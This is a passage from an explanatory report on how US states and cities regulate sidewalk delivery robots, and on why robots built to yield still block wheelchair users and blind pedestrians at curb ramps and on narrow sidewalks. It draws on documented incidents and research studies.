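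The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to personal delivery devices* (2026) favored operators most. The bill proposed a 500-pound limit and a ban on any local government requirements for the robots, and it contained no express duty to yield to pedestrians. It went to the House transportation committee on March 4.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the vehicle and traffic law* (2026) would combine a state permit with broad powers for New York City, which could limit the number of robots in an area and require companies to share incident data. The bill would allow 400-pound robots but cap their sidewalk speed at 6 miles per hour. A Georgia bill that had reached the state Senate by February would raise the sidewalk speed limit from 4 to 7 miles per hour and require a moving robot to make a sound within six feet of a pedestrian or wheelchair user, according to BillTrack50's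 *Motor vehicles; personal delivery devices; revise operation procedures and restrictions* (2026).

### Where the comparison with a pedestrian breaks down

Traffic codes have many rules about how pedestrians should behave around cars but leave most of their behavior around each other to habit. A clause that gives robots a pedestrian's duties therefore adds almost no rules for encounters on a sidewalk, so the separate duty to yield has to govern nearly all of a robot's conduct toward people there.

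Even the written duties were drafted with a human body in mind. Auburn, for example, restricts robots at crossings with push buttons, which they cannot press. A person who meets someone in a wheelchair on a narrow path understands the problem at once, can step onto the grass, and will usually move if asked. A robot has to recognize the wheelchair, follow a programmed or trained rule, and find room for its wheels.

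Some drafters dealt with these differences by exempting robots from certain pedestrian duties. Arizona Revised Statutes' *Operation requirements* sensibly drops pedestrian rules that "by their nature can have no application" to a robot. Kentucky's bill would also have dropped any duty that placed "an unreasonable burden" on the robot's operation. No human pedestrian gets that exemption. A company could use it to argue that backing up 100 feet for a wheelchair user was an unreasonable burden.

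Legislators had a practical reason to give robots the legal status of pedestrians. If a robot were a vehicle, it might need a title and registration, and most vehicles may not drive on sidewalks. But Arizona solved that problem by declaring that a robot operated within the law is not a vehicle. It kept its definition of "pedestrian" limited to people on foot and people using wheelchairs or similar mobility devices, and it required robots to yield to all of them.

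## The case for city permits with conditions

A state law can require every robot to yield, but it can't account for each block too narrow for a robot and a wheelchair to pass each other. City staff are better placed to do that because they inspect sidewalks, approve the café tables that narrow them, and hear from people who cannot get through. A city also owes its residents sidewalks they can use. Supporters of permits conclude that a company should have to get permission before doing business on them, accept conditions that suit the streets, report the results, and leave if they are bad.

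A city that requires no permit may not know that robots are coming. Dan Brotman, a council member in Glendale, California, complained that the robots "just appeared out of nowhere" and that the company had never contacted the council, according to LAist's *Delivery bots*. A permit requirement would have made the company answer the council's questions before the launch.

Permits also let a city allow robots on wide sidewalks but not narrow ones. A blanket ban keeps robots off both, and a uniform state law may prevent the city from making that distinction.

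### Rules for moving, stopping and getting out of the way

Kirkland, a suburb of Seattle, wrote unusually precise rules under the local authority that Washington State's law preserves. The City of Kirkland's *Regulation of Personal Delivery Devices* (2023) bars robots from any sidewalk narrower than five feet. When a robot comes within 25 feet of a person, it must sound a signal or bell and move to the right side of the path within five seconds. If it is on a curb ramp at that point, it must leave the ramp within five seconds.

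The width rule and the keep-right rule work well together, because a wheelchair user can get past a 24-inch robot on a five-foot sidewalk only if the robot is at the edge. The five-second limit works less well when the robot is moving. A robot at the state speed limit of 6 miles per hour and a person coming the other way at 3 miles per hour will meet in about two seconds if they start 25 feet apart, so the robot could still be in the middle of the sidewalk without having broken the rule. The limit suits a stopped robot better, because the same person would need nearly six seconds to reach it from 25 feet away.

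A robot that has broken down cannot obey either rule. Kirkland requires the company to send an employee to retrieve it within 30 minutes of learning of the problem. To meet that deadline, the company would need staff close by at all hours of service, but 30 minutes is still a very long wait for someone in the road at the foot of a blocked ramp. The City of Auburn, also in Washington, allows an hour for a robot that is blocking a sidewalk and 48 hours for one that has only failed to return to its base.

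The Los Angeles rules are more detailed about where a robot may stand. *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021), from the city's transportation department (LADOT), limits robots to 100 pounds and to 5 miles per hour on sidewalks. It defines standing still for more than an hour as "parking," which it forbids on sidewalks, and anything shorter as "dwelling," which it generally allows. But a robot may not dwell, even briefly, on a curb ramp, at a sidewalk corner, in a crosswalk, at a bus stop, or on any accessible route where it would create a barrier. Robots must also leave the clearance that pedestrians and ADA compliance require, whether they are moving or not.

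Los Angeles caps fleets to prevent crowding. A company may base up to 75 robots in the area of one neighborhood council (a local advisory body) and may use three such areas, for a total of 225. It can add three more areas if they score 5.5 or less on the city's equity index, and LADOT can approve further robots. The cap applies to each company and to where robots are based, so robots from several companies could still fill one popular street.

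Each robot in Los Angeles must also have a sign in raised characters and Braille, so that a blind person can identify it in a complaint. This partly answers the AODA Alliance's objection that a blind person could not read the company's name. It helps only if the robot stays still long enough for the person to find the sign.

San Francisco's rules of December 2017 were much stricter because the city wanted to allow only testing. The San Francisco Public Works Code's *Autonomous Delivery Devices on Sidewalks* let each company test three robots and capped the citywide total at nine. A person had to stay within 30 feet of each robot, which could travel no faster than 3 miles per hour. Testing could take place only in industrial districts, away from streets with many serious injuries, and on sidewalks that had an effective width of six feet or otherwise had room for disabled people's paths of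 travel alongside the robots. The company had to post notices for 20 days before each permit decision, and the city had to hold a public hearing.

The hearings gave residents a chance to object before the robots arrived, which a complaint line does not. But the city could learn little about an unattended fleet from nine attended robots. If a robot stalled on a ramp, the attendant could drag it away in seconds, so the long blockages that worry wheelchair users most would hardly ever occur.

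| City | Top sidewalk speed | Narrowest sidewalk allowed | Dealing with a stuck robot | Incidents the company must report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirkland | 6 mph | 5 feet | Retrieve within 30 minutes of learning of it | Accidents, equipment failures, aborted deliveries |
| Auburn | 6 mph (state limit) | 5 feet, excluding the curb | Retrieve within an hour if it blocks the way | Injuries, or property damage of $1,000 or more |
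| Los Angeles | 5 mph | Whatever leaves ADA clearance | Fix or remove within two hours of notice from the city | Collisions, theft, vandalism, hacking |
| San Francisco (testing only) | 3 mph | 6 feet, or room for disabled people's paths of travel | Attendant within 30 feet | Rule violations, complaints, malfunctions, collisions |

At least one company accepts the reasoning behind a width rule. David Rodriguez, co-founder of Robot.com, said robots should stay off any sidewalk too narrow for them to pass a wheelchair user, as Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* reports. But he would not name a minimum width, and an inspector needs a number to check a sidewalk against. Even a number can mislead if it refers to the width of the concrete instead of the clear width.

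### What a city can check for itself

An inspector can weigh a robot, test its lights and check for its Braille sign in a few minutes. Speed is almost as easy to check with a radar gun. Most of the rules that protect a wheelchair user are harder to enforce because they concern brief events on ordinary streets, where an inspector is unlikely to see them.

Location data can help a city check some permit conditions. Los Angeles requires companies to use the Mobility Data Specification, a standard format for reporting vehicle locations to a city. City staff who also had a map of sidewalk widths could look for robots on forbidden blocks or robots that stood at a corner for four minutes. Staff could not tell from this data alone whether anyone was waiting to use the curb ramp, or whether a robot moved to the right within five seconds of detecting a person. They would also need the robot's video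 and sensor logs. Auburn requires a company to give those to the police within 24 hours, but only after an incident that causes an injury or at least $1,000 of damage.

Residents can check even less, because LADOT treats data about individual robots as confidential and withholds it from public-records requests. Some secrecy is reasonable, since delivery routes reveal customers' addresses. But the city could publish a monthly count of robot stops on curb ramps without revealing any addresses.

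A company could accurately complete the reports that Los Angeles and Kirkland require without mentioning that its working robots often block people. Los Angeles lists collisions, theft, vandalism and hacking among the things a company must report, and Kirkland asks about accidents and breakdowns. The Los Angeles list is open-ended, so LADOT could ask companies to report blocked paths without rewriting its rules.

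San Francisco came closer to closing this gap. Its permits required companies to file a monthly report of every violation of the operating rules, including the rule that robots yield to pedestrians. Companies still had to notice and admit their own violations, but the city reserved the right to observe at least one test session during each permit, which gave it a small independent check.

Complaints are another source of evidence, and who receives them matters. In Kirkland, each robot displays a phone number and email address for the city, which records what went wrong and how long the problem took to resolve. Auburn's robots display the company's details instead, so the company may learn of problems the city never hears about. Los Angeles also requires a contact for the company, but it takes complaints through 311, the city's service-request line, as well. Companies must respond to those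 requests or risk losing robots or their permit.

Few complaints do not necessarily mean few problems. Coco runs 50 to 100 robots in Santa Monica, and Trevor Thomas, who manages the city's program, told Next City that complaints about people being treated "brusquely" are infrequent. That is mildly reassuring, particularly because the city has an official assigned to the program. But someone who reverses down a block to get around a robot may just go home without complaining. It would help to know how many encounters there were and how many of the people blocked reported it.

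### West Hollywood's long pilot

West Hollywood has had robots longer than most cities, and its first rules were cautious. In 2020 the council let the delivery company Postmates run three robots for three months, only in daytime and with a person accompanying each one (WEHOonline, 2024). Uber then bought Postmates, and the contract passed to Serve. In 2021 the city added more rules, including one that kept robots off substandard sidewalks.

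Four years later, narrow sidewalks were still a main complaint. The City of West Hollywood's *Disabilities Advisory Board Minutes* (2025) record that in March members objected to robots blocking narrow sidewalks that did not meet ADA requirements. They also objected that there was no formal complaint process and not enough oversight. Some wanted the city to pause the program, while others suggested different routes or shorter hours. The minutes do not identify particular blocks, so it is unclear whether the 2021 rule was poorly enforced or did not cover those sidewalks.

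A summary by the City of West Hollywood (2024) reported that Coco's robots made 2,100 trips and travelled 1,800 miles from January to November 2024, and included a map of the streets they used most. This data could help planners choose where to look for problems, but it could not settle the board's complaint, because a trip on which a robot blocked a wheelchair user is counted the same as any other.

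Paige Portwood, a West Hollywood planner, told Next City that the original agreement had no "sticks," meaning penalties the city could impose on a company that broke the terms. The city then drafted Ordinance 25-29 to give the robots their own chapter of the municipal code, Chapter 11.50. On December 1, 2025, the council considered the ordinance on first reading, along with authority for the city manager to sign agreements with eligible companies (City of West Hollywood, *Consideration of an Ordinance Establishing Regulations for Personal Delivery Devices*, 2025). The ordinance came back for final adoption two weeks later (City of West Hollywood, *Adopt Ordinance No. 25-29 (2nd Reading)*, 2025).

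The new program began on January 1, 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Its contracts include penalties for ADA violations and for leaving the permitted area, and fees that will pay for accessibility improvements. The penalties address part of the advisory board's criticism, since the city can now punish a violation without ending the program. But the city can only punish violations that someone detects, and a blocked ramp is much harder to detect automatically than a robot outside the permitted area.

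### Los Angeles asks who is enforcing its rules

The Los Angeles rules described a program intended to last one year. A city ordinance that took effect in January 2023 then authorized LADOT to run a pilot and required companies to follow the department's rules (City of Los Angeles, 2023). In a September 2025 motion, Councilmember Hernandez (2025) stated that the city had not reassessed the program's results since adopting it.

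The motion asked LADOT to assess how companies deploy and operate their robots, and to analyze who is responsible for enforcement and how to manage it. The council's transportation committee considered it on October 22 (Los Angeles City Council, 2025). Hernandez later told LAist that the report should reach the council later in 2026.

If enforcement were clear and effective, a city would have little need to ask who should enforce its rules. The 2021 rules divide enforcement among LADOT, street investigators who can remove badly parked robots, and the 311 system. A wheelchair user who meets a robot on a ramp might reasonably contact any of them, or the company, and the robot will probably be gone before anyone arrives.

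The motion is also evidence for permits. The council could order a review of the whole program because the city had kept the power to change its terms, and LADOT can alter any permit condition at any time. A company that dislikes a change has no remedy except to give up its permit. Most city councils in Pennsylvania could order the same study but would have much less power to act on its findings.

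### Coral Gables, Glendale and Culver City

Florida law gives robots the same rights as pedestrians on the sidewalk and prevents cities from banning them or limiting their number. Coral Gables, near Miami, therefore could not threaten to remove Serve's robots. Its commissioners voted unanimously for the restrictions they thought they could impose, according to the Miami Herald's *Changes are coming for the food delivery robots in Coral Gables*. The robots must yield to pedestrians, travel no faster than 7 miles per hour on sidewalks, and not loiter for more than 30 minutes unless picking up or delivering food. Serve has six months to comply.

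Vice Mayor Rhonda Anderson said that nothing had improved after months of negotiating with Serve. Anderson's main complaint was that robots "straddle the center" of the sidewalk even where there is room to move over. Serve replied that the middle is often the safest place because it keeps robots away from opening car doors and people who step in suddenly from the street. Kirkland would still require the robot to move right when someone approached. The disagreement suggests that a keep-right rule has its own risks on streets with parked cars, which a city could study during a pilot.

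The new limits deal only partly with Anderson's complaint. The duty to yield is relevant, but a robot could stand in a wheelchair user's way for 29 minutes without breaking the loitering rule. The speed limit was a compromise between the 6 miles per hour Anderson wanted and the 8 that Serve preferred. Commissioner Ariel Fernandez described a different experience from Anderson's, saying that robots had stopped to let him and other pedestrians cross first.

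In Glendale, Mayor Ardy Kassakhian raised concerns about the unregulated robots on March 31, 2026. The council voted only to discuss a moratorium at a later meeting, and its members asked staff to draft two proposals, one to regulate the robots and one to pause them. The Crescenta Valley Weekly later corrected a local headline from April 2 with the incorrect claim that the city had halted the robots.

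The council chose regulation in July, voting 3–2 for a citywide pilot, with Kassakhian among the two opponents. It will review the detailed rules later, according to Butcher in *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*. Staff had recommended a one-year pilot in a limited area, with 25 robots for each of the two companies, but Councilmember Alek Bartrosouf objected that all businesses should be able to take part. A citywide pilot is fairer to restaurants, but its results are harder to interpret because the city can't compare streets that have robots with similar streets that don't. Kirkland's ordinance would allow such comparisons because it permits up to four separate pilot areas with different kinds of streets, each covering at most 5 percent of the city.

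Glendale's staff also surveyed 38 businesses. The 13 restaurants already using robots rated their usefulness at 7.5 out of 10. Brotman had wanted to know whether the robots made sidewalks harder for wheelchair users, which a survey of businesses cannot show. Serve told the council that its 20,000 deliveries in the city meant 20,000 fewer car trips. A permit could help test this claim. Los Angeles already requires companies to send customers a survey when the city asks, and one question could be how customers would have got the meal without a robot.

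Culver City approved its one-year pilot on August 10, 2026, before it had finished writing the conditions. The council authorized staff to complete a user agreement and operating regulations, according to the city's *City Council Meeting Summary, August 10, 2026* (2026). Three members voted in favor and two recused themselves. Martin-Straw reports that the city clerk expected the agreement to strongly emphasize limiting data collection and sharing. Those limits protect passers-by from surveillance, but if the city drafts them too broadly, they could leave it without the video it would need to investigate a blocked ramp.

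With these two pilots, a company in the Los Angeles area may soon have to meet at least five cities' conditions. A uniform state law would avoid this patchwork. Next City reports that officials from different cities have been meeting to discuss their policies, and that data-sharing is one of their priorities. Neighboring cities could agree on common definitions and report forms while each city still decides which of its sidewalks are too narrow for robots.

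### Whether a city would revoke a permit

On paper, the strongest feature of a permit is the city's power to revoke it. Kirkland may withdraw permission at any time for any violation. Los Angeles may suspend a permit, cut a company's fleet, or refuse to renew. San Francisco's law required officials to revoke a permit immediately if a violation created a significant risk to public safety, and barred the company from ever getting another.

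It is unclear whether any city has suspended a permit because robots blocked people. Without a known example, companies can hardly judge how many blocked ramps a city would tolerate, and disabled residents have little reason to trust that their complaints will lead to action.

Revocation is also too severe a response to one blocked ramp. Restaurants and customers would object, the company might sue, and an official who could only revoke the permit or do nothing would probably do nothing. Companies are more likely to believe that a city will impose smaller penalties. Auburn can fine a company $200 for each infraction, and Los Angeles could remove ten robots from a neighborhood where too many had stood on ramps. San Francisco allowed administrative penalties of up to $1,000 a day for each violation, enough to matter to a company testing three robots.

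A city can also choose what happens if it never makes a decision. In Kirkland, a company must stop operating when its six-month pilot ends and can return only with an annual permit, after the city reviews complaints, accidents and the need for city staff to step in. This gives companies good reason to supply their data promptly and help the city finish the review. In Los Angeles, the robots kept running while the review was pending, so the companies lost nothing from the delay.

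## Why a robot built to yield can block the way

Operators say they already build their robots to comply with the statutes and permits. "Robots don't have rights to be on sidewalks, people do," Serve Robotics co-founder Burk Chun said, as Fortune (2025) reported. Serve's *Our commitments to accessibility* promises that a robot will recognize a wheelchair and either yield or pull off the sidewalk, so nobody has to move for the robot. Robots from Serve, Starship and Coco have still got in people's way, and in several of the best-documented cases they were following their instructions.

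### From sensor reading to movement

Many times a second, a delivery robot detects the people and objects around it, predicts where each person will be over the next few seconds, and chooses a path and speed that keep clear of them. If no path passes its safety checks, it stops.

Streeter (2026), Serve's head of safety, describes how the company does this in *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice*. Learned models interpret readings from lidar, cameras and other sensors. The software then estimates how risky each part of the space ahead is, and slows the robot where risk or uncertainty is high. Hand-written rules keep the robot within fixed limits whatever the learned models recommend.

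Errors early in this chain affect every later step. If the software labels a person with a cane as an ordinary pedestrian, it will probably predict that the person will walk at an ordinary speed and step aside easily. It may then plan a path that leaves too little room, even though the planning software is working correctly.

### People and objects that robots fail to detect

Detection software learns from labeled images, so it does best on shapes that appear often in them. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) report in *PMMA* that the main driving datasets label pedestrians, cyclists and cars but do not separate out people with mobility aids. They filmed volunteers using wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal parking lot, labeled more than 28,000 images, and trained seven detectors on them. They gave each detector an average precision score from 0 to 100, based on how well it found, labeled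 and outlined people. The best score was 72 for a person alone in a wheelchair but 14 for a person with a cane. A cane is thin, and the detectors often confused people using one with people who had no aid.

A robot that makes this mistake has still detected a person, so it may well avoid a collision. The error is more likely to affect how much time and room it gives them. The study is also a limited guide to real robots because the volunteers were graduate students acting the parts, the cameras stood on four-meter poles, and a detector that an operator trained on footage from its fleet could do much better.

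Wheelchairs vary a lot too. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* that frames and propulsion differ, and that the occupant or a bag can hide the parts that identify the chair. The models they tested did well on clean images but worse under strong blur, which a camera bouncing over broken pavement can easily produce.

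An unusual way of moving may cause more recognition errors in software than an unusual shape. DREDF, a US disability rights group, describes a researcher who tested a model for self-driving vehicles on images of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backward with her feet. The model failed to recognize her as a person and indicated that the vehicle should keep going, so it would have hit her. This is a single anecdote about a car, but a delivery robot could make the same mistake if its training images included nobody who moves like her.

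In March 2026, two delivery robots in Chicago crashed into bus shelters, which should have been easier to avoid than moving obstacles. On March 22, a Serve robot went through the glass of a shelter in West Town. Two days later, a Coco robot broke the glass of another shelter on the North Side. Coco reported no injuries from its crash, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1568* (2026).

GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) reports that Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said three sensors had failed at the same moment. Serve relies on one sensor to catch what another misses. If each of three sensors missed one obstacle in 100 and their errors were independent, all three would miss only one obstacle in a million. But cameras and lidar both depend on light, which passes through clean glass, so they are likely to fail together. Vijay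 Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested that dirt and snow make shelters easier to detect in winter and that rain can wash the glass clean. A doctoral student in Kumar's lab is developing an ultrasonic sensor, since sound does not pass through glass.

Coco gave a different explanation for its crash. Carl Hansen, a vice president there, said that dim light had made the shelter's glass hard to detect. He said a remote operator, whose job was to catch the software's mistakes, had then chosen to go through the shelter to get around one of its posts, and the robot broke the glass.

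Video confirms the crashes, but the explanations for them come from the companies, and Kumar was making an informed guess. Serve has since slowed its robots near bus shelters, and Coco has told its remote operators never to drive through one. Neither robot's fail-safe stop prevented the damage. Such a stop works only if the software or a remote operator detects a problem.

### Predicting where a person will go

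Blind pedestrians often move in ways that software trained on sighted people does not predict. They may veer in an open space, stop to explore a curb with a cane, or step into a crossing without first facing the way they mean to go. In *Text to Blind Motion*, Kim, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) recorded 11 people, ten blind and one with low vision, walking eight city routes with a cane or guide dog. Each participant wore motion sensors, with another on the cane or the dog's harness.

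The researchers then used existing software to generate movements from written descriptions of what the participants did. They measured the gap between generated and real movement with a standard score on which lower is better. One model scored 11.2 after training on a large general collection of human motion, 3.3 after training only on the blind participants, and 8.6 after training on the general collection first and then the blind participants. Adding a large amount of data about sighted people therefore made the results worse than training on the blind participants alone. Generating a movement from a description is a different task from forecasting a live pedestrian's path, and these scores cannot be converted into an error in feet.

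People who use mobility aids have worried about the same problem. Nine of the 15 people Han and colleagues interviewed doubted that a robot could navigate around them, because their aids might make them move differently from people on foot. Some wanted the robot to show that it had recognized a wheelchair.

Mark Chaney's collision with a Serve robot in West Hollywood on September 12, 2025, suggests that they were right to worry. Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* reports that he filmed the robot repeatedly swerving into his path and then braking, after which his scooter hit it. "Everywhere that I moved, it blocks," he said. He said his scooter had been malfunctioning ever since.

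Serve admitted that its system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and yielding to them had "instead caused the robot to impede their way." As Chaney accelerated to get around the robot, it then sensed a pedestrian close by and came to a full stop, which the company called its fail-safe state.

The statement left out what the system had predicted. The robot and the scooter may have kept moving to the same side, as two people sometimes do when they meet in a corridor. For example, the software predicts that the scooter will pass on the left and moves the robot right. The rider also chooses the right, so the software updates its prediction and moves the robot back just as the rider switches too. People usually settle this with a glance or a word. A robot that changed sides less often might be easier to get past, even if its first choice was wrong.

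Serve gave a more flattering account to Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025). In the part the program quoted, Serve said the robot had stopped "after attempting to cede the right of way" and did not mention impeding anyone. Chaney also claimed the robot had reversed into him, which Serve denied, according to the entertainment site Soap Central. Only Serve can say what its software was doing. Some online commenters accused Chaney of staging the collision, but Serve accepted that its robot had got in his way.

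### When every path looks unsafe

A robot can detect everyone correctly and still find no way forward. In 2010, the roboticists Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the "freezing robot" problem, in which the planning software rates every forward path as unsafe once the surroundings become complex enough. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) explains that the robot then stands still or makes needless maneuvers.

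Cautious predictions can make a robot block the way even with only one pedestrian nearby. Suppose the software allows for a person drifting up to a foot to either side for each second it looks ahead. Three seconds from now, a person two feet wide could be anywhere in a band eight feet across, which is as wide as a generous sidewalk. The software finds no safe gap, although the person will occupy only a quarter of that width.

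Better predictions would narrow the band but not solve the problem, according to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018). Even software that knew everyone's path perfectly could freeze if it did not account for cooperation. If three friends walking side by side fill a sidewalk, software that treats their paths as fixed will find no gap, even though the friends will usually drop into single file when someone comes the other way.

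Trautman, Ma and colleagues therefore built a planner that expects people to make room, and in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* they tested it against other planners in 488 runs through a university cafeteria at lunchtime. With about one person per square meter, it did roughly as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one. A common type of planner that only reacts to nearby obstacles failed when there was more than about one person per two square meters.

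The results are good evidence that cooperation helps in a crowd of people who can see the robot and move aside. But a wheelchair user on a four-foot path has no room to move aside, and a blind pedestrian may not know the robot is there. Even the cafeteria's customers hardly noticed the first version of the robot when the room was busy, so the researchers had to give it a body about the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

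Haben Girma, who is deafblind, tried a similar experiment in 2020 on a sidewalk in Mountain View, California, where the city council had voted that May to allow Starship's robots. In *The robots occupying our sidewalks*, she describes overtaking one with her guide dog, Mylo, while a companion filmed. About ten feet farther on, she stopped and turned around to see what the robot would do. It halted about a foot from the dog's nose. She waited for it to back up, but it didn't move, and eventually she walked around it.

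The robot was right to stop before it reached the dog. But it then left Girma to resolve the encounter, which she could do only because, as she points out, she has full mobility. Her account includes no explanation from Starship. The robot may have found no safe path, or its software may have been waiting for her to move. Either would cause a standoff if the person is also waiting for the robot to move.

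Girma was not in a crowd, which fits Sun and colleagues' argument that similar failures happen at low densities. They give the example of a robot and a person approaching a doorway wide enough for both. The robot dodges unnecessarily if it assumes the person will not adjust, but it may push through too aggressively if it assumes the person will behave as they would in an open room. The researchers propose predicting how each side's willingness to make room changes as they approach. They illustrated this with one simple case, so it is far from proven on real sidewalks.

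Researchers are still working to prevent freezing. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report how crowded their simulations were, so it is unclear whether the methods would work in denser crowds.

### Errors in the map and the route

The most widely reported case of a robot blocking a curb ramp may not have involved any failure to detect or predict. On October 21, 2019, Emily Ackerman, a University of Pittsburgh doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy four-lane street, while a Starship robot stood on the ramp at the far side. In an essay excerpted by NCDJ, a center for disability journalism, Ackerman wrote that the robot did not cross with the other pedestrians and did not move as the walk signal ended. The traffic light turned green while she was still in the street. She got out by forcing her chair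 up the curb beside the ramp, which causes a painful jolt and could have left her stuck halfway.

Ackerman described the incident on Twitter that afternoon, and the university paused testing within two hours, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). The next day, Starship apologized and said its robots were meant to wait behind the ramp, but that a mapping error had affected this intersection. By that night, the company had reviewed the robot's video. It sent The Pitt News a new statement with no apology, saying that Ackerman had gone "past the robot without stopping." It also told The Spoon that she had been able to get onto the sidewalk.

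Both accounts could be true, because a person who climbs the curb beside a ramp still passes the robot and reaches the sidewalk. In its later statements, Starship left out how she got there, which was the point of her complaint.

Other wheelchair users had similar trouble during the same short trial of about 25 robots. *Pitt suspends delivery robots after wheelchair user reports safety hazard* (Martines, 2019) reports that Alisa Grishman got stuck behind a robot that idled in a curb ramp for three traffic light cycles. On the same day as Ackerman's encounter, Heather Tomko could not get past a robot in the middle of a sidewalk. An error at one intersection is therefore an incomplete explanation. It would explain where Ackerman's robot was waiting, but not why it stayed there when she needed the ramp.

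Before issuing the permits, the city had required Starship to meet with a local accessibility program, but that consultation did not prevent the problem. Starship changed its maps to leave more space at crosswalks and resumed testing under human supervision, according to CBS News' *Food Delivery Robot Resumes Testing On Pitt Campus*. The university declared the service operational in January 2020, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*.

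A routing error can put several robots in the way at once. Coco gave this explanation for a cluster of its robots in Chicago in August 2026. It told ABC7 Chicago (*Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk*, 2026) that it had cleared the robots "within minutes," corrected the routing and introduced safeguards. A runner's video confirms the cluster, but Coco is the only source for the cause, the duration and the fix.

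A cluster of robots can block a sidewalk even if every robot in it is avoiding collisions correctly. Two 24-inch-wide robots side by side leave only 12 inches of a 60-inch path, and robots that yield to anything nearby may end up waiting for each other.

### Why engineers treat a stop as safe

A fail-safe stop suits a saw or a conveyor belt, which is dangerous mainly while it moves and which nobody needs to get past. A stopped delivery robot is usually harmless where people have room to walk around it, but on a curb ramp or a narrow path it can harm people by blocking their way.

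Serve's safety framework shows how a company can overlook the difference. Streeter defines harm by the energy that reaches a person's body through a collision, heat or an electric shock. A robot parked on a ramp transfers no energy, even if it strands a wheelchair user in the road. Serve treats a robot that cannot proceed as a "lower-severity" situation, which a remote supervisor handles without escalating, but it escalates a detected impact at once. Serve does address blockages by designing its robots to yield, but a long blockage could still occur without anyone recording it as a safety failure.

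A robot should stay where it is only if the expected harm from staying is less than the expected harm from moving out of the way. A fail-safe stop in effect sets the expected harm from staying at zero. Suppose backing slowly off a ramp carries a one in 10,000 chance of bumping someone, and staying carries the same chance that a car will hit the person waiting in the road. The robot should move, because the car would do far more damage.

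A sudden stop can also cause a collision, as it did with Chaney. Streeter says that Serve's robots brake at about half the acceleration of gravity, to match pedestrians, bicycles and cars. At that rate, a robot moving at 4 miles per hour stops in about a foot. A scooter rider following at the same speed, with a one-second reaction time, travels nearly six feet before starting to brake. If the scooter hits the stopped robot, the energy of the collision comes from the scooter's motion, and its rider may be the one who gets hurt.

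Remote operators are supposed to keep stops short, but they need a working connection and must be free to respond. If the connection fails, a stopped robot will probably stay put until the connection returns or someone collects the robot. None of the companies mentioned a lost connection in the explanations above, so it is unclear how much this problem contributes to blockages. Even with a good connection, an operator who took 20 seconds to respond could be too late to help someone who is still in the road when the light changes.

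### Backing up, pulling aside and keeping off the ramp

One alternative is to avoid places where the robot is likely to get stuck. *Frozone* (2020) presents software that predicts where pedestrians would leave the robot without a safe move and steers it around that area in advance. This approach does not require people to make way, which is an advantage for disabled pedestrians. But it needs space for a detour, which a narrow sidewalk between a wall and traffic does not have.

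A robot that backed up would have helped Ackerman and Girma. To do so safely, it needs good rear sensors, because a child or another wheelchair user may have come up behind it. Backing up could also confuse a blind person who has found the robot with a cane and started to walk around it. Reversing slowly with a distinct sound would reduce these risks, though the sound would not help someone who is deafblind.

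Serve says its robots pull aside. On a wide sidewalk this is probably the best response, but the robot has to choose the correct side and may need to leave the pavement. It could get stuck in mud or drop off the curb into traffic. It could also block a blind person who is following a wall or the edge of the grass.

A robot that has moved aside can't reliably tell whether it has left enough space. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) uses a survey in which people with canes, walkers, wheelchairs and scooters judged whether they could get past barriers in street photographs. The researchers sorted the answers into 260 combinations of barrier and mobility aid, and at least 80 percent of people agreed in only 36 of them. Two manual wheelchair users may disagree about the same gap because they differ in strength, type of chair or how much risk they accept. A robot should therefore keep making room until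 the person has passed, even if its measurements suggest the gap is wide enough.

Operators could have robots wait on the near side of a street until the far ramp and the space beyond it are clear, as drivers do at a crowded intersection when there is no room to leave it. This would prevent some blockages, but a robot moving at 3 miles per hour takes about 11 seconds to cross a 50-foot street. In that time, a wheelchair user could reach the far ramp from 40 feet away, and the robot would have to wait in the road or try to use the ramp at the same time.

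The robot would also need somewhere to wait before crossing. Ackerman told The Pitt News that she did not know whether any such place existed. On a 48-inch sidewalk, a 24-inch robot waiting behind the ramp leaves too little room for a wheelchair, so the rule would only move the blockage a few feet. Robots should probably avoid crossings like that.

*L2B* (2020) proposes a robot that can ask nearby pedestrians to move out of its way. This may work well in a station full of commuters, but it makes pedestrians responsible for getting the robot unstuck. A wheelchair user with no room to move cannot comply, and Girma would not have heard the request.

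The best fallback therefore depends on location. Stopping is reasonable on a wide sidewalk. On a ramp, a functioning robot should normally keep moving slowly until it is off the ramp, with a remote operator watching if possible. Operators already store maps of their routes, so they could mark the ramps and narrow stretches where an ordinary stop is not acceptable.

A robot with a dead battery or a broken motor cannot follow any of these rules, and someone has to move it by hand. Serve's robots have fail-safe mechanical brakes. Such brakes usually lock when the power fails, which keeps a robot from rolling into traffic but makes it harder to drag off a ramp. An external release would let a passer-by clear the way, but it would also make the robot easier to steal.

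## How often robots get in the way and how badly people are hurt

Most of the failures described so far became public because someone complained or filmed the robot, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. Calculating a rate requires both the number of times robots blocked or hit people and the total number of encounters, and no city or operator appears to have published both. Researchers have counted encounters in a few places, but mostly in places that are easier for robots to navigate than a crowded city street.

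### What researchers saw on campus and on the street

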